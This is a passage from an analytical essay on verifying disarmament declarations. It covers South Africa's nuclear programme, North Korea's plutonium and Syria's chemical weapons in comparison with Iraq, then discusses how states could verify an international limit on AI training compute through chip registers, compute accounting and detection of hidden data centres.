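David Lake, a political scientist whose work Debs and Monteiro had criticised, accepted much of their argument but objected to their account of the uncertainty. In a reply published with theirs, he wrote that nearly everyone, and certainly everyone in the Bush administration, was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing banned weapons. He argued that scholars should therefore explain why officials were so sure, rather than how they acted under doubt. He also asked why Saddam obscured the truth when war was so likely, and suggested that Saddam was trying to deter Iran and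 opponents at home. Debs and Monteiro answered that American officials were not certain Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or be sure of detecting a future attempt.

Lake's objection about costs is more damaging. He argued that the administration judged success by whether it removed Saddam and failed to consider realistically what governing Iraq afterwards would cost. Suppose officials put the cost of the war at 10 and the harm from Iraqi weapons at 100. They would need to be only 10% sure that Iraq had the weapons to justify attacking. If a realistic estimate of the war's cost, including the occupation, was 60, they should have been 60% sure. Even when the theory shows that a decision follows from a government's estimates, it cannot show that those estimates were reasonable.

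The theory also depends most on the nuclear threat, where the evidence against Iraq was poorest. ElBaradei had told the Council that he had no evidence of a revived programme. Blix told Pomper and Kerr that the nuclear field was the most important but probably offered the weakest case for intervention, because Iraq would have needed a long time to rebuild. Debs and Monteiro can reply that Washington also feared what Iraq might do later. But a government that demanded proof of Iraq's future conduct had set a standard Iraq could not meet, because no declaration or inspection in 2003 could have proved what it would do in 2010.

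Other scholars doubt that the weapons were the main reason for the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) places Debs and Monteiro in a "security school", which holds that American leaders mainly wanted to protect the country after the 2001 attacks. A rival "hegemony school" argues that those leaders wanted to preserve and extend American dominance and used the weapons as a pretext. Historians still disagree about whether the diplomacy of late 2002 was a real attempt to avoid war or a way to justify a war Bush had already chosen. If he had already decided, better evidence from Iraq might have lost him allies and votes in the Council, but it probably would not have stopped the invasion.

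## How South Africa and Syria tried to show they had disarmed

In January 2003 American officials held up South Africa as a model for Iraq. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, named it along with Ukraine and Kazakhstan as a country that had really decided to disarm, and contrasted its openness with Iraq's evasions. The comparison accurately reflected how South Africa treated inspectors from 1993 onwards, but it omitted that South Africa had also dismantled its weapons in secret. South Africa did not mention the weapons during the first 16 months of inspections, and it finished destroying most of its classified weapons documents the day before it admitted that the weapons had existed.

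The IAEA still accepted South Africa's account within six months of that admission. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, and inspectors still had not accepted its declaration more than 12 years later.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Someone who owns three guns and accurately describes two of them to the police has made a correct but incomplete declaration.

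Inspectors can check the declaration's correctness by measuring each item it lists. To check its completeness, they need outside evidence, such as how much a factory could have produced, because undeclared items aren't on any list.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes two tasks for its inspectors. The first was to check that South Africa had the amounts of uranium it declared. Inspectors do this for any country that signs a safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA inspect and account for nuclear material. The second, which the agency's member states requested in September 1991, was to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear material and installations was complete. To do this, the inspectors had to reconstruct about 15 years of uranium production.

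### Six bombs and a late admission

South Africa's prime minister approved a small nuclear deterrent in 1974, and its scientists finished the first device in November 1979. By 1989 the country had six, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). All were gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The uranium came from a pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria.

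The government stopped production in November 1989. On 26 February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered staff to dismantle the weapons, melt down the uranium and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state nuclear company. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. The dismantling ended on 6 September, when the last of the uranium reached the AEC, ten days before the country's safeguards agreement took effect.

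The treaty required South Africa to account for its nuclear material but not to reveal its past weapons work. Waldo Stumpf, the head of the AEC, later said the government had feared that an earlier admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. De Klerk told parliament about the former programme on 24 March 1993.

### How the IAEA checked the uranium

South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant, which had closed in 1990. The inspectors thought these were not enough, so the AEC agreed to provide the plant's accounts and electricity data, the records of a second, larger enrichment plant, and figures for all imported uranium. Safeguards agreements require states to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The IAEA wrote that it was fortunate nobody had destroyed them.

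The inspectors checked random samples of the records for consistency and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. Enrichment uses a lot of electricity, so secret production should have shown up in the power figures. The figures began only in 1980, so they did not cover the plant's first period of making highly enriched uranium, from January 1978 until technical problems stopped production in August 1979.

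The most important test was a material balance for uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of it. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large quantity of depleted uranium, so the amounts should satisfy:

U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the enriched product + U-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

Suppose a plant takes in 100,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 700 kilograms of U-235. It makes 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, containing 360 kilograms of U-235. The other 340 kilograms stay in the depleted uranium, at a concentration of about 0.34%. If staff record this concentration as 0.32%, about 21 kilograms of U-235 will seem to be missing, which is close to the 25 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

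In 1992 the balance for the real pilot plant showed a discrepancy, and poor measurement of the depleted uranium was a likely cause. The AEC had tracked the enriched product carefully but had no formal programme for checking its measurements of the depleted uranium, which was worth little.

The inspectors made four more visits and went back through the records of particular operating periods and shutdowns with AEC staff. They also received technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's unusual process. The additional information substantially reduced the discrepancy. In September 1993 the IAEA wrote that, given the normal uncertainties in such data, it was "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent. It used the same phrase in concluding from a separate check that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared.

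Neither IAEA report gives the size of the discrepancy before or after the extra work, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the test was. The second enrichment plant also had a discrepancy, which was still unexplained when the agency reported in 1993. The inspectors had given it lower priority because the plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

### How the IAEA checked the weapons

After de Klerk's announcement, the agency added nuclear weapons experts to its team. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995) recall in *在南非的核查* (Verification in South Africa) that the news complicated a task that already depended on extensive cooperation. All three were current or former IAEA safeguards officials.

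The team audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium between the AEC and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the weapons. It concluded that all the uranium supplied for weapons had come back and was under safeguards. It also compared the weapons' construction logbooks with the handwritten lists from their dismantling, and checked the identification numbers on the surviving parts. Inspectors visited every site they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed, and watched crews fill two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete.

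South Africa had kept no records of dismantling the parts of its first device or of its experimental models. It had also not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, because staff had considered these ordinary metals. The AEC refused to name the foreign suppliers of some of its uranium and withheld the shipping documents.

The inspectors recommended destroying the remaining drawings and parts that revealed the bomb's design, because they could have helped someone else build one. They recommended keeping the archive records for only three months, in case of further questions. Destroyed papers in Iraq left inspectors unable to establish how much agent there had been, but in South Africa the production accounts, the most important papers for establishing quantities, had survived.

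De Klerk's admission also showed that the earlier inspections had missed things. In 1992 inspectors had asked to visit Vastrap, the Kalahari site, and were shown a corrugated metal building that the air force said it used as a store and workshop. They reported no evidence of nuclear testing there, which was consistent with South Africa's later account that it had abandoned the site in 1977, but they did not mention the two shafts. The AEC had also told them about an abandoned plan for a "research reactor" near Mosselbay. In 1993 it emerged that the reactor could have produced plutonium and tritium for weapons.

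Husayn Kamil's documents made UNSCOM much more suspicious of Iraq in 1995, but de Klerk's admission did not have the same effect on the IAEA. One good reason is that South Africa had already declared the uranium from its bombs. The admission explained where that uranium had been, while Kamil's documents contradicted Iraq's declarations.

The IAEA reported that it had "found no indication" that any sensitive weapons parts remained usable, but it did not say it had proved that none did. It planned to rely on South Africa's standing invitation to visit any site connected with the old programme, and to ask for access to other sites case by case. The agency's member states took note of the report and asked South Africa to remain fully transparent.

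### North Korea's plutonium

At about the same time, measurements showed that another declaration was false. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant at Yongbyon and analysed the dust. Half of any plutonium-241 decays into americium in about 14 years. Separating plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. About 5% of the isotope decays in the first year and about 14% within three years.

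The samples pointed to several operations in different years, which proved the declaration false. They could not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated, which might have been a few more grams or several kilograms. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Syria's declaration under Assad

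Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed many people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The treaty required President Bashar al-Assad's government to declare all its chemical weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.

Ships removed Syria's declared chemicals in 2014, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). But none of this could show that Syria had declared everything.

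The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to examine the gaps. Assad's government repeatedly amended its declaration as the inspectors raised questions, but the new versions did not satisfy them. The OPCW has since reported 26 outstanding issues and resolved only seven. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

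The best evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete came from the use of chemical weapons. In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the OPCW's Executive Council inferred that Syria had not declared its whole programme. The sarin is very strong evidence for this, because Syria had either kept the sarin or its ingredients since 2013 or made more, and it had declared neither. The chlorine is weaker evidence, because it has many civilian uses.

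Nobody had comparable evidence against Iraq in 2003, because there had been no recent attack that required a hidden weapon.

The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities used for the attacks and all others it still had, and to resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation.

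### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities opened sites and archives to the OPCW. Its director-general said in *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) that this followed "11 years of obstruction by the former regime". Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved. It began a complete new inventory of the programme.

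By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these locations and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. That month a team working in northern coastal and central Syria found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). France told the UN Security Council that the discovery had only begun to reveal what Assad had hidden.

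Syria corrected its declaration on 15 June 2026. The foreign minister said at a press conference that the correction added a production facility, two storage facilities and hidden munitions (Xinhua, *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). On 26 November Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

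Two days earlier the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, had told member states that there was "important progress" in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). But in October she and the foreign minister were still discussing a road map for closing the file. The minister said mines, damaged sites, and records that the old government had hidden or destroyed made this harder.

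The number of resolved issues was seven in March 2026, before the discovery of the munitions, and still seven at the end of June, even though Syria had corrected its declaration by then. New evidence can show that a declaration is false long before inspectors know enough to replace it with a complete one.

### The missing cylinders

Syria's new government also had an episode much like Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the Assad era told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The cylinders might have counted as chemical weapons, so the OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place until inspectors could visit safely.

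When the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw components that "may have been part of the gas cylinders", according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

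As in Iraq, inspectors had some fragments and an official account, but no count of their own. Syria, however, took the inspectors to the scrapyard within two days and opened an investigation, while Iraq did not admit its secret destruction until March 1992. Syria's quick admission made an innocent mistake a more likely explanation, but it did not show what had been in the cylinders or whether all 75 had been destroyed.

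On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete everything the Council demanded in 2020 first. Syria had not done this, so in November 2025 the member states allowed the Council to restore the rights on the basis of progress. Abdulghany stresses that the Council did not accept the declaration as complete and that all of Syria's obligations remained.

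### Comparison with Iraq

The table compares the three countries on the points that mattered most to whoever had to judge their declarations.

| | South Africa | Syria | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving records | Uranium production accounts from the mid-1970s on; most weapons papers destroyed | More than 100,000 documents handed over since Assad fell; others hidden or destroyed | Few records of the secret destruction or of biological production |
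| Physical traces | The uranium from the bombs | Munitions, buried barrels and chemical samples | Fragments, and agent dumped in the ground |
| Motive to disclose | Weak before 1993, for fear of Iraq-style inspections | Weak under Assad; strong for his successors | Weak, since confession would expose old lies and probably not end sanctions |
| What disclosure earned | Acceptance by the IAEA within six months | Voting rights, with 19 issues still open | More questions and continued sanctions |
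| Doubt tolerated | A reduced discrepancy at one plant and an open one at another | Enough to restore rights, but not to accept the declaration | No agreed limit |

South Africa's biggest advantage was that it still had the material from its weapons. After its crews melted down a bomb, inspectors could still weigh the uranium. Iraq's crews had blown up bombs and poured anthrax on the ground, so even an honest official in 2003 could have offered little more than fragments, soil samples and memories.

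The motives are harder to compare. Syria's new leaders could blame Assad for any hidden bombs, while Saddam would have had to admit to his own deception. Hans Blix suspected that pride mattered too. He told Pomper and Kerr that Iraqi officials had quibbled over whether five or ten inspectors could enter a house that turned out to be empty. He thought they had decided to accept the UN's demands but allow no more intrusion than necessary.

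Syria also received something in return for partial disclosure, which Iraq rarely did. Pauly recommends separating demands in this way, so that a government can escape part of the punishment by meeting some of them. The OPCW gave up little by restoring Syria's vote, because inspections continued and Syria still had to destroy its weapons. For Iraq, by contrast, relief from the main sanctions depended on a finding that it had disarmed.

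### Cooperation or a change of politics

Rice argued that South Africa succeeded because it cooperated. A rival explanation is that other governments wanted to welcome back a country that was ending apartheid, so they overlooked gaps they would not have forgiven in Iraq.

The uranium accounts support Rice's view. The inspectors rejected South Africa's first offer of records as insufficient, found a discrepancy, and reduced it by going through old operating data with the staff who had run the plant. South Africa could not have obtained thousands of records from the 1970s and 1980s through goodwill abroad. But that goodwill might have made the inspectors more willing to believe the AEC's explanations, and nobody outside the agency can rule this out because no figure for the discrepancy has been published.

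The rival explanation fits the other gaps better. South Africa withheld shipping documents, gave inspectors a misleading picture of its reactor plans, and destroyed weapons papers during inspections. Similar conduct counted heavily against Iraq. But most of South Africa's gaps were less dangerous. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb from depleted uranium alone, and the inspectors wanted the weapons designs destroyed. They were most demanding about highly enriched uranium, where a mistake could have left enough missing for a bomb.

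A country did not need to change its politics to get a favourable technical finding from the IAEA. The same agency judged Iraq's nuclear file while Saddam remained in power, and by the end of 1998 it had no nuclear disarmament issues left to resolve there, despite some remaining doubts. Garry Dillon, one of the officials who wrote about the South African case in 1995, was by then also deputy head of the IAEA's Iraq team. The agency was willing to accept some uncertainty about a hostile dictatorship when it could account for the dangerous material. But its finding did not free Iraq from sanctions.

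The Syrian case supports the same distinction. Inspectors found weapons that Assad had hidden because the new government cooperated, but they did not judge the declaration any less strictly. Other governments did begin to treat Syria differently while the doubts remained. They restored its rights before it had met the original condition, little more than six months after the cylinders had disappeared from the base near Aleppo.

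This leniency was partly justified. A new government has less reason than its predecessor to protect the old weapons, so gaps in its evidence are weaker grounds for concluding that it is hiding weapons. But it might still want to keep some, so the inspections had to continue.

The South African model was therefore only partly useful as advice to Iraq in 2003. Iraq could have let its scientists speak freely and corrected its false accounts, as South Africa eventually did. But it could not have recovered records it had never made or had burned in 1991. The United States had also already indicated that compliance on weapons alone would not end the sanctions.

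## What could show that no prohibited AI training took place

No agreement to limit AI training is in force yet, so states that make one could avoid Iraq's problem of missing records by deciding in advance what to keep. They would still have to prove that nobody had carried out a larger training run than the agreement allowed, and only some parts of that claim would be easy to check.

### Training runs and limits in FLOP

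A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The model is a long list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, computers pass data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce those errors. They repeat this a huge number of times.

The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so they usually sit close together, joined by very fast cables. One common chip, Nvidia's H100, can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (simple sums on decimal numbers) per second. The size of a run is the total number of these operations, or FLOP:

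FLOP = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty that sets limits in FLOP, a measure of computation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The treaty uses computation as a rough substitute because inspectors can check it by monitoring chips.

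The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would require approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. These limits are strict, since developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three other proposals that would ban training runs outright above a threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in one and 10^27 in the other two.

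### Four claims a state would have to support

A state that wanted to show it had kept to such a limit would have to support four separate claims. The table compares each with its nearest equivalent in Iraq.

| Claim | Is it bounded? | Nearest Iraqi equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody used the declared chips for a prohibited run | Yes: known chips and a known number of hours | The uranium under seal at Tuwaitha |
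| There are no undeclared chips | No, though the number of chips ever made sets a ceiling | The imported Scud missiles |
| No prohibited run took place before monitoring began | In time, but only old records can support it | The secret destruction of 1991 |
| Nobody is keeping a forbidden model | No: a model is a file that anyone can copy | The seed stocks of the biological programme |

Most research on verification concerns chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the task into checking what states declare about their computing and checking that they have left nothing out. The IAEA faced the same distinction between correctness and completeness in South Africa. Koopmanschap and Barten use three categories: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding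 hidden ones. Neither scheme has a separate category for training runs that finished before monitoring began or for models that someone has kept.

### Checking the declared chips

The simplest measure is a chip register. Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to report the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registers to the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. A register can show how many declared chips there are and where they are, but not what they are computing.

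The draft also tries to prevent a repeat of Iraq's mistake in 1991, when it destroyed banned weapons without inspectors present. No state would be allowed to destroy chips on its own, and broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until they were destroyed under supervision. A state that followed this rule would never have to prove years later that a missing chip had been destroyed.

Inspectors could check what a data centre's chips are doing by repeating some of the work. The operator would keep a log of every job, including the code and data. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the log, ideally in a separate data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. If the results matched, the log would probably be accurate for those parts.

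Random checks are powerful because inspectors do not need to repeat much of the work. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false records if 0.1% of all records were false. The number of checks needed does not depend on the number of records. Nobody could calculate the inspectors' chance of detection in Iraq. But the paper's calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a false record when they check it, and it covers only data centres they know about. Repeating an AI computation exactly is also difficult.

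Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would make such logs harder to falsify. It would sit on the cables that carry data in and out of a data centre and record a fingerprint of everything that passed, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the data. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints. If they asked about one, the operator would have to produce the original data for a confidential check. The device's main purpose is to stop anyone from secretly taking the results of an undeclared job out of the building. It would not directly prevent the job itself.

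A cheaper method would be to limit the links between chips. With current techniques, training a model requires far more communication between chips than running a finished one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a data centre into small groups of chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. The chips could still run existing models, but the groups could not efficiently combine for a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not anyone's code. The method would become less reliable if researchers found ways to train models with much less communication.

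On-site inspectors could count chips, compare serial numbers and install cameras. The draft would require chips to be switched off whenever other methods could not provide enough assurance, and inspectors could confirm that they were off. Supervised shutdown is the most reliable of these methods, because a chip without power cannot train anything. It is also the most restrictive, because nobody can use the chips for permitted work either.

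Baker and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. These methods could produce evidence on any of the four claims, including those that no device in a data centre can test. It is uncertain how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Rihab Taha's staff kept quiet for years about the anthrax they had dumped at Radwaniyah, so the silence of a few frightened employees would be weak evidence that no prohibited training had taken place.

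### How ready the methods are

The table draws on the assessments by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and the draft treaty.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Register with on-site counts | How many declared chips there are, and where | Usable at once if states grant access |
| Repeating parts of declared jobs | That the logs are accurate | Needs more research and a data centre both sides trust |
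| Limits on links between chips | That a group of chips cannot efficiently join a large run | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology |
| Monitoring devices added to existing chips | Whether the chips are doing what the operator declared | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Security features built into new chips | The same, with the smallest margin of error | Two to five years for the best versions |
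| Supervised shutdown | That the chips computed nothing | Usable at once |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | That a violation happened, if someone reveals it | Usable at once, with uncertain results |

These estimates assume someone makes a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart published theirs in November 2024 and warned that the vast majority of the methods they described needed years of research first. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chip security features, so they left the estimate of two to five years unchanged.

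Work continued on a small scale in 2026. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology. Cankaya and colleagues presented their device as a design, and estimated that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the devices and chip features until research advanced substantially.

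*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 1 December 2026) concluded that the technical tools were still not ready to use. Its author, who is not a specialist, thought that a treaty to pause training at that time would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. The strictest agreement would be the easiest to verify, because it is simpler to show that a chip did nothing than that it did only permitted work.

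### A balance of chip time

Inspectors could also draw up a material balance for computing, counting chip-hours instead of shells. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator reports what the chips did, and inspectors confirm as much of the report as they can. They then work out whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a prohibited training run.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and its jobs use 40% of that capacity on average. Over a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, it can perform:

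100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The table shows an invented balance for that year.

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours (millions) | Share | Equivalent in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total available | 876 | 100% | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Running existing models, confirmed | 701 | 80% | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| Permitted training, confirmed | 26 | 3% | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Switched off, confirmed | 131 | 15% | 1.9 × 10^26 |
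| Remainder | 18 | 2% | 2.5 × 10^25 |

The 2% remainder is 25 times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, though it would be an excellent result in most kinds of accounting. Inspectors would have to explain all but about 0.08% of the chip-hours to show from the balance alone that the data centre could not have carried out a prohibited run.

Estimating how much of their capacity the chips used causes a similar problem. If the true average was 41% rather than 40%, the data centre performed about 3 × 10^25 more FLOP than the inspectors calculated, an excess of about 30 times the limit. Baker and colleagues list estimating this percentage for a given job as an open research question. An AI balance for a large data centre would be much more sensitive to such errors than South Africa's uranium balance, because the prohibited amount is such a small share of the total.

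The same balance would be more useful with a higher limit. A remainder of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP is 2.5 times a limit of 10^25 but a fortieth of a limit of 10^27. Under the 10^27 limit, inspectors could rule out a prohibited run in this data centre even if they never explained the missing hours. They would still have to consider whether several data centres had worked together.

As in Iraq, gaps in the accounting might have an innocent cause, such as crashed jobs, faulty meters or careless records. Unexplained minutes scattered across thousands of separate chips would be less worrying than a week in which a large, well-connected group of chips had no log.

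Random checks would work better than the balance for a low limit. If every record covered the same amount of computing and 0.1% of the year's records were false, the false ones would account for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the draft's limit, and 3,200 checks would probably find at least one of them. But inspectors cannot repeat a job that nobody recorded, so they would still need a nearly complete log.

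An agreement on AI has an important advantage over the Iraqi case because computers can record their own jobs automatically as they run, while Iraqi soldiers had to write down how many shells they fired during a war. If operators fingerprint the logs when they are created, inspectors can later detect changes. The disadvantage is that the evidence has to be recorded while the computers are running. Inspectors who doubted Iraq's count of R-400 bombs in 2003 could still dig for fragments, but computing leaves no comparable physical remains.

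### Looking for undeclared chips

Perfect logs from declared data centres would not show that a state had no others. Inspectors searching Iraq for anthrax faced the same problem, but inspectors looking for data centres would start with better information because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies supply the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the chips. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory and track them to declared data centres.

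The closest parallel to counting AI chips is UNSCOM's count of Iraq's imported Scud missiles, because the supplier's records gave a total that did not depend on Iraq. UNSCOM had no such total for the anthrax that Iraq made itself. Manufacturers' records could provide a similar total for AI chips as long as a few cooperative companies make them all. China's growing domestic chip industry makes an independent total harder to get, because its production figures would come from a state whose compliance was in question.

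Chips that already exist are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China in general. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Inspectors with access to sales records should be able to trace more chips than outsiders can, though they could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

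Large data centres are easier to find because they use a lot of electricity and need distinctive cooling equipment. Satellites can reliably detect facilities with about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody has tried to hide them. Detection quickly becomes less reliable below that size. If a state deliberately hides its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten think that undetected sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure is based on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

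How much this matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long a facility would take to reach each of three proposed limits, assuming the same chips and 40% use as before.

| Chips in the facility | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a state would need a very large hidden facility to exceed the limit within a reasonable time, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding it. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a facility about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect could exceed the limit in three days. Satellite searches alone could therefore provide strong evidence of compliance with the higher limit but not with the lower one. Verifying the lower limit would depend much more on tracing chips and on informants.

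Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on AI agreements, begins with the American and Soviet talks of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were hard to detect. States could likewise limit only training runs large enough to detect. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Their reasons are sound if the danger is as great as they think, but a low limit would still be hard to verify.

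### Earlier training and hidden models

The draft treaty avoids many questions about the past because it does not outlaw models trained before it takes effect and limits only their further training. Developers have already released many of these models publicly, so trying to collect every copy would be pointless. An agreement that banned existing models would begin much as Resolution 1441 did, by requiring states to explain what had happened to things they already had.

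Some uncertainty about the first few months would remain. The ban on large runs would presumably apply at once, but states would have 120 days to register their chips. In that time, the data centre with 100,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, 400 times the limit. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by starting with the biggest sites. Scher and colleagues think these could be located within days or weeks, and suggest a schedule that would cover sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days.

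To check any period before they arrived, inspectors would have to rely on the operator's logs, electricity bills and staff. Electricity data helped the IAEA in South Africa because the enrichment plant had only one purpose. A data centre might use about as much power to run an old model as to train a new one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could distinguish training from running a model by power use alone if a state was trying to deceive them. The operator's logs would be better evidence, but without fingerprints recorded at the time, they would amount to another declaration.

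The hardest claim to support is that nobody is keeping a forbidden model. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. No search could cover every drive in a country. Inspectors could use Cankaya and colleagues' device to make it harder to take a model out of a monitored data centre, but this would not help with models trained before monitoring began or on undeclared chips.

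If a government discovered that one of its laboratories had trained a forbidden model, and wanted to admit this and destroy the model, it would find the destruction harder to prove than Iraq did. Inspectors could watch the laboratory erase the file, but this would prove only that one copy was gone. When UN inspectors watched Iraq destroy a missile, they knew that Iraq had one fewer. Even the weapons Iraq destroyed in secret left warhead fragments and live anthrax in the soil, while a deleted model may leave almost nothing.

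A hidden model has limited uses without chips to run it. Running many copies at once, or training the model further, would take a lot of computing power, which inspectors could look for. This approach resembles Scott Ritter's proposal to judge Iraq by its capabilities rather than account for every shell. It has a similar weakness, because a single copy of a dangerous enough model might do serious harm on a few chips.

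### How falling compute needs weaken a fixed limit

The amount of mustard agent needed to fill a shell did not change between 1991 and 2003, but the computation needed to train a model with given abilities keeps falling as developers find better training methods and better data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it has been falling by a factor of three every year. The table shows how this would affect a limit of 10^24 FLOP if the trend continued.

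| Years after the agreement | Starting-year equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run | Limit needed to hold abilities constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

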